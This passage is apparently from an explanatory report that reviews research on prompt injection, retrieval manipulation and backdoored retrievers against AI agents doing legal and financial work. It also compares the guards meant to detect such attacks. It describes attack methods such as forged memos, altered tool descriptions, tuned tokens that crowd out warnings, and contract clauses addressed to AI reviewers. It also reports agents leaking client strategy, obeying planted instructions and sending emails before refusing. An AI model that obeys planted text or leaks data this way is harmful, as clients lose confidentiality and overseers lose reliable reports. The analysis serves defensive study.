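| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7 | 15.5 | 40.7 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6 | 26.2 | 65.0 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7 | 54.8 | 76.6 |

Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent, but in their own results OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 resisted third-party attacks better overall. Legal attacks succeeded more often than financial ones against seven of the eight agents. Being good at the job offered little protection, as Gemini 3 Pro completed the most ordinary tasks (87%) and was also the easiest to attack through a third party. Most of the models tested now have successors.

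The choice of framework sometimes lowered the attack success rate. Financial attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 40% of the time under OpenAI's framework and 26% of the time under OpenClaw. For legal attacks, the framework made almost no difference. According to the paper, this is because legal attacks arrive inside ordinary file data, which both frameworks pass to the model in the same way.

The legal tests simulate a firm with 195 invented client files, a document vault and a library of real court decisions. The agent's jobs include reading files, researching the law, and drafting and sending documents. Four of the twelve attack goals involve leaking confidential material: sending a legal email to the wrong person, sending the case strategy to an outside address under the guise of routine correspondence, giving the strategy to the opposing lawyer, and putting privileged information into a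 court filing. Each of these goals has 17 tasks. Across all 68, GPT-5.4 leaked material in 34 under OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.2 in 40. Gemini 3 Pro leaked in 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 in one.

Getting the agent to email the wrong person was usually the easiest of these attacks. It succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 12 of 17 tasks, while getting the same agent to pass on the strategy as routine correspondence succeeded in 7. The numbers are small, but they fit what Chen and colleagues found in the financial tests, where attacks worked best when they changed one detail of something the agent was already going to do, such as the number of shares in an order. Attacks that inflated an order succeeded 40.7% of the time on average, compared with 3.2% for attacks that tried to empty the portfolio. A leak that only requires adding a recipient to an expected email is therefore a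 particular worry for a law firm.

### What does the 64% figure mean?

In the legal tests, attacks that only planted text in the firm's files succeeded 64% of the time against GPT-5.1. Because of how the attacks were built, this rate overstates the chance that a forged document will fool an assistant.

For each task, a second AI agent wrote an attack and tried it on GPT-5.1. It then received an analysis of what had gone wrong and tried again, for up to five rounds, and the researchers kept the best attempt. GPT-5.1 was the surrogate, meaning the model that stood in for all later victims while the attacker practised. A task thus counts as a success if any one of five attempts worked. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, a 64% success rate over five would mean about 18% for each:

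1 − (1 − 0.185)⁵ ≈ 0.64

Each attempt built on the last, so they weren't independent, and 18% is only a rough guide to how much the selection could add.

A third of the legal attacks planted text in the files, a third altered the descriptions of what the agent's tools do, and a third did both. Against GPT-5.1, these succeeded 64%, 91% and 95% of the time, respectively, or about 83% on average. The same saved attacks succeeded less often against other models: 66% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 58% against GPT-5.4, both under OpenAI's framework, and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6.

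The lower figures could also understate the risk, since nobody had tuned the attacks for those models. A seller can't see how the buyer's assistant responds, but can guess which commercial model the law firm uses and test attacks on it.

The 64% figure also describes an attacker with more access than a counterparty usually has. The attacks most often added a forged memo to the firm's document vault or changed the firm's notes on the case. Chen and colleagues present these as the work of an insider or someone who has broken into the document system. A seller can upload contracts to a shared folder but can't normally write in a partner's notes.

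Planted text alone was far less effective against financial agents. It succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.1, again after tuning, and only 1% to 4% of the time against the GPT models tested later under OpenAI's framework. Altered tool descriptions succeeded against those later models 47% to 55% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to agents treating a tool's description as official documentation and a web page as someone else's text. The 60% for Gemini 3 Pro in the table combines both kinds of attack, so it is weak evidence of what a company could achieve by publishing text alone. The financial tests also planted text in stock pages and news articles, and text planted in an annual report might work better or worse.

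### Why forged memos are hard to resist

Chen and colleagues also had the user ask outright for things that were plainly wrong, such as a forged court order or a bribe to a witness. Most of the models usually refused. GPT-5.4 complied in 3.5% of these legal tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 1.5%, but Gemini 3 Pro complied in 24%.

A forged memo works better because it can contain instructions that lawyers routinely follow, such as a court's order to exchange settlement positions or a partner's request to copy someone into an email. An assistant that ignored such instructions would be of little use. The forged memo is also stored in the same place as real ones, and its wording may give the model no reason to doubt it.

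In one test, partners at a simulated law firm asked an agent running GPT-5.4 for a privileged memo on their strategy in a patent case. The attacker had planted a forged memo in the firm's vault that cited an invented court order requiring both sides to exchange their settlement positions, and had altered two tool descriptions to match it. The agent emailed the client's strategy to the opposing lawyer. A careful junior lawyer would have checked the court's records for the order, and the firm gave its agents a tool for doing so.

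Claude Opus 4.6 followed planted instructions much less often than GPT-5.2 did. Opus 4.6 followed the instruction in 9.5% of the legal tasks, ignored it and finished the user's job in 77%, and did neither in the remaining 13.5%. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in 66.2% of the tasks and ignored it while finishing the job in 20.3%. Opus 4.6 resisted the instruction in 119 of the 132 tasks in which GPT-5.2 followed it.

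Opus 4.6 usually ignored the planted text without mentioning it. This protects the client in that task, but nobody at the firm learns that the file contains a forged memo, and the next assistant to read the memo may act on it.

The paper also warns that Opus 4.6 is much less resistant when an instruction looks like an ordinary step in the work, such as a note asking to add someone to an email. Its results only partly support this. In the 17 tasks about misdirected emails, Opus 4.6 never complied, under either framework. It did worse when the planted text affected what a document said; in 6 of 17 tasks, for instance, it wrote improper personal factors into advice on sentencing. Opus 4.6 seems to have been better at protecting information than at keeping forged instructions out of its legal analysis.

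An agent can also refuse too late to prevent harm. When the user was the attacker, GPT-5.2 failed to complete 81 of the 200 legal attacks under OpenAI's framework. In 22% of those failures, it took a harmful action it couldn't undo, such as sending an email, before it stopped. OpenClaw's failed runs contained no such actions. A firm that checks only whether its assistant refused could miss a leak.

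### Leaks through the agent's own searches

An agent can also leak information by searching the web, even when nobody has planted anything. Suppose the law firm's assistant reads the memos on the acquisition and then looks up the manufacturer's largest customer, its pension deficit and the rules on takeovers. Each search is harmless on its own, but anyone who sees all three could guess that someone is planning to buy the company. This attack needs only two of the three conditions, confidential data and a way out, which the searches provide.

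In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an observer could learn. They built 1,001 chains of questions in which the answer to one question helps find the next answer. Most of the chains mix private company documents with public web pages. The observer in their test is a language model that sees only the agent's web searches, in order. In practice, the observer might be the search provider, or someone who runs a browser extension or a service that the searches pass through.

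In one example, an agent is researching a supermarket chain called Lee's Market. Its first two searches are about how much the chain's online traffic grew in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private document, then searches the web for something else that involves that figure. The observer combines the searches and concludes that traffic grew by 15%.

The study measures leakage in three ways, each harder for the observer than the one before. The last column gives the range across six models, none trained for this task, on 344 test chains.

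| Measure | What the observer has to do | Share of chains that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Intent leakage | Guess what the agent is trying to find out | 25% to 54% |
| Answer leakage | Answer a question about the private documents | 6% to 22% |
| Full-information leakage | State a true private fact without being given a question | 2% to 15% |

The study's broader overall score counts a chain as leaking if the observer gets any private answer or fact at least partly right. By that score, Gemma 4 31B leaked in 9.7% of chains and GPT-OSS-20B in 42.9%. Gemma also completed the most chains correctly, so better research didn't necessarily mean more leaking.

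Gurung and colleagues treat intent leakage as the mildest of the three, though they note that it can matter for critical business questions. In an acquisition it could be the worst, because a rival who learns that a law firm's client is studying the manufacturer has learned the secret, even without any figures from the memos. Measured intent leakage also rose the most with a stronger observer. On a sample of 100 chains from a small model, Qwen3-4B, the usual observer guessed the intent in 51% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 96%. Opus 4.7 also graded its own guesses, so part of the rise may come from more lenient grading.

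Telling the agents to protect private information cut Gemma's overall leakage from 9.7% to 1.9% but left StepFun-3.5-Flash's at about 40%. Where the instruction helped, it was mostly because the agents searched less.

Training Qwen3-4B to do better research raised the share of chains it completed from 49% to 59%, but it also raised leakage from 34% to 52%, partly because the model searched more. A second version, which was also penalized in training for searches that gave information away, completed 58% of the chains and leaked in 6.5%. It still searched more than the untrained model, but it named the company in 17% of its searches instead of 43%. On the 100-chain sample, with Opus 4.7 as the observer, this version leaked in 14% of the chains, compared with 52% for the untrained model. Opus 4.7 could still guess what the agent was researching in 76% of the chains.

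These percentages probably overstate the risk in ordinary use. The researchers picked questions that tend to make an agent put private details into a search, and the observer saw every search for one task in order, with nobody else's mixed in. The documents belonged to three invented companies, none of them a law firm or an investment firm, and the models were fairly small. But lawyers and analysts often research one company at a time, and its name alone may reveal a deal.

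## How can a warning be kept from reaching the model?

The analyst agent's note may omit the going-concern warning because the model never received it. The warning has to survive text extraction and then outscore enough other passages to reach the top-k. An attacker who wants the model to obey a planted instruction has to get it through every step, but an attacker who wants to suppress a warning only has to make it fail at one. (A model can also read a warning and leave it out, which is a separate problem.)

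### Text that stays in the file

Contracts and draft reports often circulate as Office files. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, compared what a person sees in such files with what ten widely used extraction programs extract. Li put a unique marker in each of many places where a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file can hold text, then checked which markers each program extracted. In 31 of these places, at least one program's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of them, a program extracted text that is normally invisible, such as a hidden spreadsheet row, and in the other 12, a program dropped visible text.

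Eight of those 12 places are in Word files. A Word file is a bundle of smaller files, with the main text in one and the headers, footers and footnotes in others. A program that reads only the main text misses the rest, but its output still looks complete. Two of the six programs tested on Word files missed six kinds of visible text, including footers, footnotes and text boxes, and the best program missed one kind.

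Limits, exceptions and disclaimers are especially exposed because drafters often put them outside the main text. The statement that a seller's sales forecast is unaudited might be in the footer, and the exceptions to a contract's cap on the seller's liability might be in a footnote. Li points out that an answer can then omit the limit that matters even though every sentence in it is correct. The notes to a company's accounts, which often discuss going-concern doubts, are less exposed than their name suggests because they are usually ordinary pages of text, not Word footnotes.

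A warning can be lost without anyone intending it. In a sample of 1,000 real Word documents, Li found text in the footers of 56%, in the headers of 24% and in the footnotes of 13%. Much of this text is probably unimportant. But the common use of footers also helps an attacker, because a contract with a warning in its footer looks like any other contract, and the seller can say that the warning was on the page for everyone to read.

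To test whether the loss affects answers, Li wrote a pump manual with the maximum safe pressure in the footer and gave it to four chat assistants and four coding agents, ten times each. In 46 of the 80 trials (58%), the answer lacked the limit and didn't mention any problem. Gemini and three of the coding agents missed the limit every time, Claude's chat assistant missed it in six of ten trials, and ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code never missed it.

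A better model would not have helped much. Li gave three current models the extracted text without the footer and asked for the maximum pressure, and all three replied in every trial that the document didn't state it. When the limit was in the main text, they always found it. That answer is at least useful, since it might lead someone to open the file, but a portfolio manager who asks only for a summary gets no hint that anything is missing.

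Extraction can also change a warning without removing it. Excel can display a figure in thousands, so that a cell containing 1,000,000 shows as $1,000. Six of the seven programs that read spreadsheets passed on the larger number, which misled the assistants and agents in 70 of 80 trials. On one slide, the words "Contractor indemnifies Client" came out with the two parties swapped, so a contract summary would name the wrong party as the one who pays for a loss. This error misled the assistants and agents in half the trials.

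The test files were constructed rather than real filings or contracts, and there were only a few for each kind of attack. Li also did not measure PDFs or web pages, the formats in which investors tend to receive annual reports.

Text can be lost again when the embedding model turns a passage into a vector. Contriever, one of the embedding models that Chang, Bao and colleagues tested in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, accepts at most 512 tokens, or very roughly a page. If the system stores longer passages and cuts off the excess at this step, a warning in the last paragraph has no effect on the vector, and the passage is ranked only by the text before it.

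### Crowding out the warning

Suppose extraction has worked and the retriever gives the model the five highest-scoring passages (k = 5). When the portfolio manager asks about the company's financial health, the going-concern warning scores 0.74 and ranks fourth. If someone then adds two passages to the store that score 0.79 and 0.76, the warning drops to sixth and doesn't reach the model.

| Rank | Before | After |
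|---|---|---|
| 1 | New bank loan, 0.82 | New bank loan, 0.82 |
| 2 | Cash forecast, 0.80 | Cash forecast, 0.80 |
| 3 | Cost cuts, 0.78 | Planted passage, 0.79 |
| 4 | **Going-concern warning, 0.74** | Cost cuts, 0.78 |
| 5 | Dividend policy, 0.71 | Planted passage, 0.76 |
| 6 | Pension fund, 0.69 | **Going-concern warning, 0.74** |

The warning is now sixth, so the model doesn't receive it. The planted passages didn't have to be the best matches for the question. They only had to score above 0.74, and a single one would have left the warning in fifth place. In general, a warning at rank r drops out of the top k once an attacker adds

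k − r + 1

passages that outscore it. Here that is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. A warning in first place would take five, so the attack is harder when the manager asks directly whether the company might fail. Retrieving more passages helps too, since with k = 10 the attacker would need seven.

The planted passages can be true and don't need to contain instructions. A company that has to disclose a going-concern doubt could add several upbeat paragraphs about its refinancing talks to the same report. A seller can upload as many documents as it likes. Either tactic would be hard to tell apart from thorough disclosure, especially since risk sections are already long.

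The attack is harder if a second model reranks a larger pool, such as ten passages, and picks the best five. The warning in sixth place would still be in that pool, and the reranker might move it back up. Keyword search should also help when the question and the warning both use a standard phrase such as "substantial doubt".

Chang and colleagues measured how much competition a planted passage faces, though they did not test displacement. For each question, they looked at the score of the fifth-best genuine document. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, this score averaged 0.75 when their planted text got into the top five and 0.82 when it didn't. Planted text is therefore less likely to be retrieved from a store full of close matches. But the warning isn't necessarily safer in such a store, because if dozens of passages about cash and debt have nearly the same score, a small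 change can push any one of them below the cutoff.

### Lowering the warning's own score

An attacker who can edit the warning can lower its score directly, without adding competing documents. In the example, the original warning would also drop to sixth if its score fell below 0.69. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) lowered documents' rankings by adding ten tokens to the end of each one. They assumed that the attacker didn't know the users' questions or which retriever the victim used.

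The attack relies on retrievers grouping texts by subject. Li and colleagues used an openly available language model to find tokens that moved a document away from its subject, and they expected other retrievers to place it outside the group too. Under their theory, a retriever that separates subjects well should be more vulnerable. The results give this some support, since the two retrievers that found the fewest relevant documents before the attack also lost the least.

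Li and colleagues measured recall, the share of relevant documents that reach the top 25 or top 50 results, and averaged it over four collections of questions, on economics, psychology, biology and robotics. The worst-affected of the seven retrievers, based on the Qwen1.5 language model, found 35.8% of the relevant documents in its top 25 before the attack and 28.5% after it. In the top 50, its recall fell from 44.2% to 37.5%. Five other retrievers lost between 1.1 and 4.2 percentage points in the top 50. The last, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, dropped only from 33.3% to 32.9%.

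The economics questions are the closest to financial material, though they don't concern company filings. The Qwen1.5 retriever's recall in the top 25 fell from 31.4% to 22.3% on these questions, so it found over a quarter fewer relevant documents. Another retriever's recall in the top 50 barely changed, from 39.5% to 39.2%. An agent often receives only five or ten passages, and the study doesn't report recall for lists that short.

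The results without an attack are arguably more worrying. On this deliberately difficult benchmark, every retriever left more than half of the relevant documents out of its top 50. If an investment firm's searches were even roughly as hard, it would miss far more warnings through ordinary retrieval errors than through this attack.

The edit also takes some skill. Li and colleagues adapted an older method, in which a language model simply writes text meant to make a document harder to find. This backfired, and the Qwen1.5 retriever's recall in the top 50 rose from 44.2% to 49.4%. The researchers think the model kept writing about the document's subject, which made the document a better match.

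A reranker provides limited protection because it can't restore a document that the retriever has already left out. Li and colleagues tried two combinations of retriever and reranker, and the attack still worsened the rankings in nearly every test.

The attackers in this research are ordinary contributors, such as someone who edits a Wikipedia article or replies in a forum thread that a search system later copies. But an outsider can't normally edit a company's annual report. Those who could alter a warning are mostly the company that wrote it, a seller preparing files for a buyer, or an employee who can edit the firm's stored copy.

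Splitting documents into passages limits the attack further. A string at the end of a 200-page report would affect only the last passage, so the attacker would have to put it next to the warning, where a reader might notice the odd words. A company that wants its warning to rank badly could instead write it in vague language that doesn't resemble the questions analysts ask, which would be less conspicuous. The experiments on appended tokens don't show how well vague wording would work.

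There is some evidence that vague queries make searches worse. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite factual claims using persuasion techniques. Automated fact-checkers, which use the claim itself as the search query, had more trouble finding the evidence on Wikipedia. Manipulative wording did the most damage because it removed concrete details. An analyst agent that checks a chief executive's statement against the company's filings might have the same problem if it searches with the executive's own words.

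### A retriever with a hidden trigger

The attacker can also tamper with the retriever instead of the documents. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) trained retrievers that worked normally until a particular word or symbol appeared in the user's question. The retrievers then favoured passages with little relevance to the question, which pushed the useful evidence down the ranking.

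The tests used two retrievers and 1,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge collections, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Answers were scored with F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the correct answer's. Without the trigger, the tampered retrievers' scores stayed within two points of the originals. With the trigger, they fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points, in one case from 54.0 to 25.6 on HotpotQA. A firm that tested such a retriever only on questions without the trigger would probably find nothing wrong.

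The trigger can be an ordinary word, such as "author", which was one of those tested. Answers to 90 unmodified questions that already contained the word also scored 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers. In principle, an attacker could choose a word that analysts use when they ask about a company's debts, though the experiments used no legal or financial terms.

Letting the agent search again didn't solve the problem. In another version of the attack, for at least 99.8% of questions, the trigger made the retriever return an irrelevant article about Pavia Cathedral in every round of searching. The agents searched about one extra time per question on average, and their answers still got worse. The attack kept working partly because the system added the user's original question, which contained the trigger, to each new search. An agent that searched only with its own reworded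 questions might sometimes drop the trigger.

This attack requires much more access than uploading a contract. The attacker must control the retriever's training before the firm installs it, and must know enough about the firm's documents to build suitable training examples. The firm must then adopt that retriever, for instance by downloading it from a public model repository. A software supplier has this opportunity, unlike a seller or an outside emailer, and its retriever could affect every client that used it. The tests also measured whether answers got worse in general, not whether the attack could reliably hide one chosen warning.

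### Does planted text survive a real search?

Many tests of indirect injection put the attacker's text straight into the model's prompt. They show how the model responds to the text, but not whether a search would have found it. Two groups of researchers have tested retrieval and reached conclusions that sound quite different.

Chang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) conclude that the threat is practical. They planted one document for each of 100 ordinary questions from each of 11 public collections, then checked whether it reached the top five results. A document containing only an instruction to the model never reached the top five in any collection. When they added about ten tokens chosen to match the question, the document reached the top five nearly every time in most collections. In the two hardest collections, it usually took about 15 tokens to raise the success rate above 80%.

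On FiQA, the financial collection from the extraction tests, seven of eight embedding models returned the planted document every time, and the eighth, from OpenAI, returned it 90% of the time. Newer and larger embedding models were no safer.

These results are for an attacker who knows the question and can test text on the victim's embedding model. According to Chang and colleagues, this can cost as little as $0.21 per question. The attacker doesn't need the exact wording, because rephrasing the question reduced retrieval of the attacker's text by less than ten percentage points in most collections. Guessing the wrong embedding model weakened the attack more. Text prepared for a small Qwen model reached the top five results with OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, though text prepared for OpenAI's model did much better on the other models.

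They also planted emails in the Enron archive and asked agents ten questions that the mailbox's owner might ask. The agents often reworded a question before searching, but the planted emails still reached the top five results at least 98% of the time. The agents didn't always follow the instructions in the emails they retrieved. GPT-4o ran the attacker's program in no more than 4% of trials when working as a single agent, but in 72% to 80% when working in a system of several cooperating agents. A passage planted to crowd out a warning works as soon as it takes a place in the top five, whether or not the agent follows any instructions in it.

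Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, conclude that earlier studies overstated the threat. They tested product search on Amazon data, where the attacker wants a shopping assistant to recommend a particular product. They used seven published attacks to edit the descriptions of products that had ranked tenth. In the full test, a retriever picked ten products, a language model reranked them, and the top five went to a model that recommended three. For comparison, they also ran the attacks without the retriever, so the edited product was always among the ten.

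| Type of attack | Still in the top ten after the search | Recommended, search skipped | Recommended, full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed instruction to ignore the task | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Persuasive text written by a language model (three attacks) | 88% to 95% | 50% to 57% | 40% to 54% |
| Strings of tokens tuned to sway the recommending model (three attacks) | 71% to 77% | 1% to 2% | 1% to 2% |

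The search step weakened the fixed instruction the most, because the instruction diluted the product description and made it a poorer match. One of the persuasive attacks did better in the full test, rising from about 50% to 54%, because its text repeated the shopper's query and the retriever ranked it higher.

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, text that only gave orders to the model did badly in the search, while text that matched the question usually got through. Chang and colleagues' bare instruction was never retrieved because it had nothing to do with the question. The fixed instruction in the shopping tests survived 59% of the time because it was attached to a product already on the list.

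Their results for strings of tokens are also compatible. Chang and colleagues chose tokens to influence the retriever, and the tokens worked. The strings in the shopping tests were meant to influence the model that writes the recommendations, so it isn't surprising that they didn't improve the product's ranking.

Both groups also found that testing without the search gives misleading figures, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. GPT-4o-mini ran the attacker's program in 4% of trials when Chang and colleagues put their planted text directly into the prompt, and in 22% to 26% when the text arrived through a search.

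The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far these results generalise. Chang and colleagues tested no reranker or keyword search, so a system with both might resist their attack better. But a reranker might not help, because the one in Yin and colleagues' shopping tests moved edited products up the list. Yin and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-8B, for both reranking and recommending, and chose it partly because it was known to be easy to attack. A different model might have promoted the edited products less.

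In the law firm's case, the seller's position is closer to the Amazon merchant's, because an edited contract is already relevant to the lawyers' questions and so has a good chance of being retrieved. An outsider who emails the firm doesn't have that advantage.

A planted passage that takes one of five places displaces another passage. Both groups counted how often the planted text got in, but neither recorded whether anything important dropped out. None of these studies followed a warning in an annual report or deal document from the file to the final answer. The closest material is FiQA, a set of short answers to financial questions, which are much easier to search than a 200-page filing with one paragraph that matters.

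## How can an agent read a warning and still leave it out?

A warning can reach the model and still be missing from its answer. The other side may have added an instruction to reach a particular conclusion, or a claim that the matter is already settled. Other planted text can make the model refuse to answer, or answer so vaguely that it leaves out the warning. In each case the going-concern passage is in the prompt, so better extraction or search wouldn't help.

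Models also miss problems when nobody is attacking them. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) planted discrepancies in contracts to create more than 7,500 test cases. According to *How Hidden Phrases in Legal Documents Can Manipulate AI Review* (2026), a survey of such research by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, models often missed the subtle discrepancies and had even more trouble explaining why they mattered legally. A missing warning is therefore poor evidence of an attack, which makes real attacks harder to detect.

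### Contracts that address their reviewer

A chatbot can treat most instructions inside a document as suspicious, but an agent reviewing contracts can't, because contracts consist largely of instructions. They tell the parties what they must and must not do, and which clauses override others. The other side wrote many of these instructions, and the agent's job is to take them seriously.

The US law firm Kilpatrick Townsend warns in an alert, *Prompt Injection Hacking*, that an opponent could plant text in a document so that the recipient's AI tools overlook problems or suppress negative analysis. Documented cases in contracts are still rare (hidden text in court filings is better known), so researchers have had to build their own examples.

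Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, divide such text into two kinds. An "unauthorized review direction" steers the reviewer towards a conclusion. An "unauthorized scope claim" states that somebody has already settled the question, or that the subject lies outside the agreement, and leaves the reviewer to defer without being ordered to.

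They wrote nine templates that direct the reviewer. Two are blunt orders to disregard the model's instructions and record a particular answer. Two imitate the software around the model, one by posing as the result of an earlier review stage and the other by faking the point where the document ends and the operator's instructions begin. The other five look like legal drafting. One resembles a note that a lawyer forgot to delete. Real contracts contain such leftovers, so the sender has an excuse. Two are clauses dictating what an automated reviewer must record, one names a single section as the only source a summary may cite, and one declares a subject out of scope and asks the reviewer to omit it.

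The three scope claims are statements either that both sides' lawyers have already approved the relevant terms or that the terms are in a separate letter. Such statements are often true, because companies put sensitive terms in side letters and lawyers sign off on clauses. A reviewer can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is true, and one that treated every such sentence as an attack would be wrong much of the time.

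These attacks can produce different wrong answers. Suppose the buyer's lawyer asks whether a supply contract lets the manufacturer's largest customer leave after a change of control. Planted text might get the assistant to answer "no", to record that the contract doesn't cover this, or to cite only a harmless section.

### Eleven guards against five search patterns

Heimann and colleagues tested whether prompt-injection guards, small classifiers that scan text before the main model reads it, could detect these attacks. They ran eleven guards on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the SEC. The guards scanned each contract in passages, which for most guards were about 512 tokens long. A contract counted as flagged if any passage scored above the guard's standard threshold. To measure detection, the researchers inserted each attack into 60 contracts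 from each set and compared every altered contract with its original.

All three authors work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company that supplied the private contracts. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but other researchers can repeat the tests on the public set.

The table shows seven of the guards and a baseline of five search patterns for stock phrases about ignoring earlier instructions. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of clean contracts flagged. The last two give the percentage of review-directing attacks caught with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms.

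| Detector | Clean, private | Clean, public | Caught, private | Caught, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| TestSavant | 78.6 | 78.0 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| PIGuard | 8.6 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 31.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 21.3 | 23.9 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4 | 11.8 | 38.0 | 31.5 |
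| Five search patterns | 0.3 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Some guards flagged nearly every contract, while others rarely flagged anything, even the attacks. No guard both raised fewer false alarms and caught more attacks than the five patterns. The patterns are still a weak defence, since they catch only two of the nine attacks and an attacker can evade them by avoiding the stock phrases.

Even the best guard, from Horizon Labs, was in large part detecting that text had been added, whether or not it was harmful. Given an altered contract and its original, the guard scored the altered one higher about 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But it also did this 73% to 83% of the time when the added text was harmless, such as an ordinary clause about sending notices.

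The same guard had done well on other kinds of text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the outputs of agents' tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Horizon Labs' guard caught 82% of the attacks in one agent benchmark and all of them in another. PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in a benchmark whose material had been part of its training, but only 2% in the benchmark where Horizon Labs' guard caught 82%. Liu argues that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training data. A contract looks very different from a calendar entry, so a law firm can't rely on a vendor's score from another kind of text.

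### What the guards were reacting to

Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences that varied what an instruction asked for, whom it addressed and how it was worded. Adding a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions raised the average score from the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 from about 0.04 to 0.94. What the instruction asked for made little difference to most of the eleven guards. Only Wolf Defender clearly separated harmful requests from a harmless one, flagging the harmful ones 28 percentage points more often. Seven guards gave a lower score to an instruction addressed to an AI reviewer than to the same instruction addressed to "you", although a contract clause addressed to an AI reviewer should be more suspicious.

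Surrounding text also made attacks harder for a guard to detect. ProtectAI's first version flagged three of the four least disguised attacks when given them alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained them. Attacks written as legal clauses mostly went undetected even on their own, and none of the guards could usefully detect the scope claims.

The guards' ranking also changed with the review question. The main test used a question about service levels, which are measurable promises such as how often a service will be available. When the researchers switched to a question about confidentiality and adapted the attacks to match, ProtectAI v2 went from worse than guessing on the private contracts to fairly good. A firm that tests guards on only one question could therefore choose one that performs badly on another.

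### How many alarms would be real?

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still be too high for contracts, because each contract gives the guard many chances to be wrong. The median contract in both of Heimann and colleagues' sets has 13 passages. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of clean passages, and its mistakes are independent, the share of clean contracts it flags is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹³ ≈ 0.12

If the seller uploads 200 clean contracts of that length, the guard will flag about 25 of them. It would flag 38% of clean contracts that run to about 48 passages, a length that a tenth of the public contracts exceed.

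A guard's mistakes in a single document are unlikely to be fully independent, since a passage it misclassifies often has similar ones nearby. In Liu's results, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs, and the tasks had about 3.5 outputs each. If the mistakes were independent, about 71% of tasks would have been affected, and the measured figure was 69.1%. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of outputs, which would predict about 70% of tasks, but only 59.8% were affected. The formula is a reasonable guide, but it can overstate the share of tasks affected.

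The next question is how many alarms point to a real attack. Suppose 1% of incoming contracts are hostile and the guard catches 90% of those. Out of 1,000 contracts, 10 are hostile and the guard flags 9 of them. It also flags about 121 of the 990 clean ones. The share of real attacks among the alarms is

9 / (9 + 121) ≈ 0.07

A lawyer who investigates every alarm would find nothing wrong in 13 cases out of 14. Nobody knows what share of contracts is hostile. If one in 1,000 were, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. The 90% detection rate is also optimistic, since the best guard in the test caught 38% on the private contracts.

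If 1% of contracts are hostile, half of the guard's alarms would be correct only if it flagged no more than about 0.9% of clean contracts, or roughly one false alarm per 1,400 passages.

If the software deletes the passages that a guard flags, a false alarm could suppress a warning without any attacker. ProtectAI v2 reacted about as strongly to a common opening for legal clauses, which means that the clause applies despite the rest of the agreement, as to the stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions. Lawyers use that opening for exceptions and overrides, which are often what a reviewer most needs to see. Heimann and colleagues recommend alerting a lawyer instead of blocking the text, though they point out that people stop paying attention to a guard that is usually wrong.

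### Using a language model as the guard

General-purpose language models did much better when the researchers asked them whether a passage contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. Claude Opus 4.8 always ranked the altered contract as more likely to contain such text than the original, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, did so about 97% to 98% of the time.

Haiku's main weakness was flagging harmless text addressed to an AI reviewer. One test clause asked any automated reviewer to include the agreement's effective date in its answers. Haiku flagged this clause in at least 80% of contracts, while Opus did not flag it.

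This suggested a cascade, in which Haiku reads everything and Opus rereads only what Haiku has flagged. On the 60 private contracts, the cascade caught 90% of the review-directing attacks, the same share as Haiku alone, but raised no false alarms on clean contracts or on the harmless request. It cost less than a sixth as much as having Opus read everything. The second reading removes most false alarms before a lawyer sees them.

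The evidence for zero false alarms is weaker than it seems. Haiku's reported rates, 1.67% on the private contracts and 5.00% on the public ones, match one and three contracts out of 60. They don't match any whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510. Opus's zeros probably come from the same small samples. A guard that wrongly flagged 5% of contracts would still have about a one-in-20 chance of flagging none in 60.

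Both models also caught some of the scope claims that the specialised guards couldn't detect, and Haiku caught more than Opus. In a cascade, Opus can overrule Haiku, so it may discard some of those correct alarms.

### Would the reviewer obey?

Heimann and colleagues measured only whether guards detected the planted text, not how often a contract reviewer would follow it, so an attack that every guard misses could still fail. In the simulated law firm described earlier, planted text in the files often changed what agents wrote or sent, but those attackers had tuned their text and could write to the firm's own records.

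Other evidence comes from tasks that only resemble contract review. The law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec describes an experiment in which researchers hid text in scientific papers and asked GPT-4o to review them. In 240 trials, hidden commands to give a good review had no measurable effect, but a hidden request worded as a preference and formatted to imitate the chat system raised the average score from 7.93 to 9.79 out of 10. The firm also reports a test on 100 Indian Supreme Court decisions, in which a legally irrelevant reference to authority changed one model's verdict in 37% of cases and another's in 33%.

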